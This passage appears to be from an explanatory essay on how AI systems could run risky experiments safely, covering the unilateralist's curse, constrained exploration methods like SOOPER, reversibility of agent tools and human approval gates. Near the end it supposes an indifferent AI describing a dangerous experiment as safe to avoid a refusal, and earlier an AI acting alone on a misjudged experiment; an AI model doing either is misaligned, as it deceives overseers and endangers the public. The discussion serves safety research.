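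A more capable AI could also run experiments that had no natural precedent. Stars have survived cosmic-ray collisions with more energy than the LHC's, which is evidence that the LHC is safe. An AI could not rely on this evidence if it built an accelerator whose collisions had more energy than any caused by cosmic rays. Greater ability could therefore make an AI's safety arguments more reliable but also lead it to experiments for which good safety arguments are harder to find.

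Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* also calls for a devil's advocate, and describes even a one in a million chance of error as alarmingly high when the world is at stake. An AI could assign thousands of copies of itself to the opposing team. But copies with the same training might all overlook the same flaw, so people, or AIs from other developers, could be more useful.

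### Several AIs deciding separately

If several AIs could each run the same dangerous experiment, one that misjudged the danger would be enough for it to happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if all the AIs want what is best for everyone. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm and released them, and their descendants became a major pest.

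In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with a random error, and acts if its estimate is above zero. If *p* is the chance that one agent wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, then with *N* agents:

Chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and about 97 per cent with 20.

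This assumes the agents make independent errors. A thousand identical copies with the same evidence would probably make the same judgment, so the group would be about as likely to act as a single agent. The curse is a greater danger when AIs from many developers reach their own conclusions.

AIs that understood the problem could reduce it without communicating. Each would assume that it was the most optimistic, since its decision matters only if all the others refuse. In another version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, the only agent able to act should do so if its estimate of the action's value is above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* likewise argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. But to set the right threshold, an AI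 has to know roughly how many others could act, and it might not know this if some of them were hiding.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing evidence, obeying existing laws or holding a vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines the following year. A vote among AIs would be harder to justify if the people in danger had no say. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but don't settle who should vote.

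*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support so much conformity. Bostrom and colleagues accept that dissidents acting alone have often brought progress, but suggest that we may remember their successes better than their failures. History is also a poor guide to experiments that could kill everyone, because if one had done so, nobody would be left to record it.

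### Exploring within limits

Engineers have tried to make exploration safe by restricting how an AI learns. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reviewed the main methods, most of which researchers had developed for robots and simulated agents. It gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them, and who needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

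One approach is to change the AI's objective so that it plans for the worst case, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does, or is penalized for unpredictable results. But this protects only what the objective measures, so an AI that was indifferent to people would carefully protect its laboratory but not the city next to it.

Another method starts from demonstrations of safe behaviour, much as Mentee relies on its mentor. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe a recent version called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy, learned from old records or a simulator, and a separate measure of harm. The AI may try something new as long as:

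harm so far + pessimistic estimate of the harm to come if the cautious policy takes over next < safety budget

SOOPER, a method developed by Wendl and colleagues, lets an AI explore only while it expects to stay within a safety budget. Otherwise, a cautious policy takes over immediately. The AI can also practise dangerous actions in its own model of the world, where each run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have stepped in. Wendl and colleagues proved that the AI will very probably stay within its budget throughout training. SOOPER did better than rival methods in standard simulations, and they also tested it on real hardware.

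The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe, that the AI's model accurately represents its uncertainty, and that the measure of harm includes everything that matters. Nobody could guarantee that these assumptions hold for an entirely new kind of experiment. The budget also limits average harm, so it could allow a small enough chance of catastrophe. And the method discounts later harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, harm 1,000 steps later counts for less than one twenty-thousandth as much as harm now, which would be a serious weakness if a microbe spread slowly.

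Simulation lets an AI make its first mistakes without hurting anyone, but Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

They also suggest letting an AI explore freely inside limits where it can recover from any mistake. A small drone can try almost anything high above the ground, because there is time to correct a mistake before the drone crashes. This approach requires knowing which actions are reversible, which can be difficult even for software. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 software tools that AI agents use into five classes and puts 115 in the least reversible one. That class includes tools that send information to outsiders, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. The labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the others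 as harder to reverse.

An action that looks reversible may not be. If an agent changes a file and later restores the old version, it may erase work that a colleague has added since. In a laboratory, an AI could throw away a failed sample, but it couldn't recapture a microbe that had escaped.

Human oversight is the remaining method. *Look Before You Leap*, which trained language models to explore better, recommends it for high-stakes actions, along with restricted environments and monitoring. Amodei and colleagues had warned that an AI might take exploratory actions too often or too quickly for people to check. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 1,209 recorded runs of an AI agent doing ordinary tasks. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A person could handle that for one agent, but a million such runs a day would produce about 1.6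 million requests.

If the AI decided for itself which actions were risky enough to need approval, an indifferent AI that expected a refusal would have a reason to describe a dangerous experiment as safe. Waghmare and Sufi instead use a separate program to decide. It normally treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible and asks a person first. In an unexplored place, few actions would be familiar, so the program might have to ask about almost everything.
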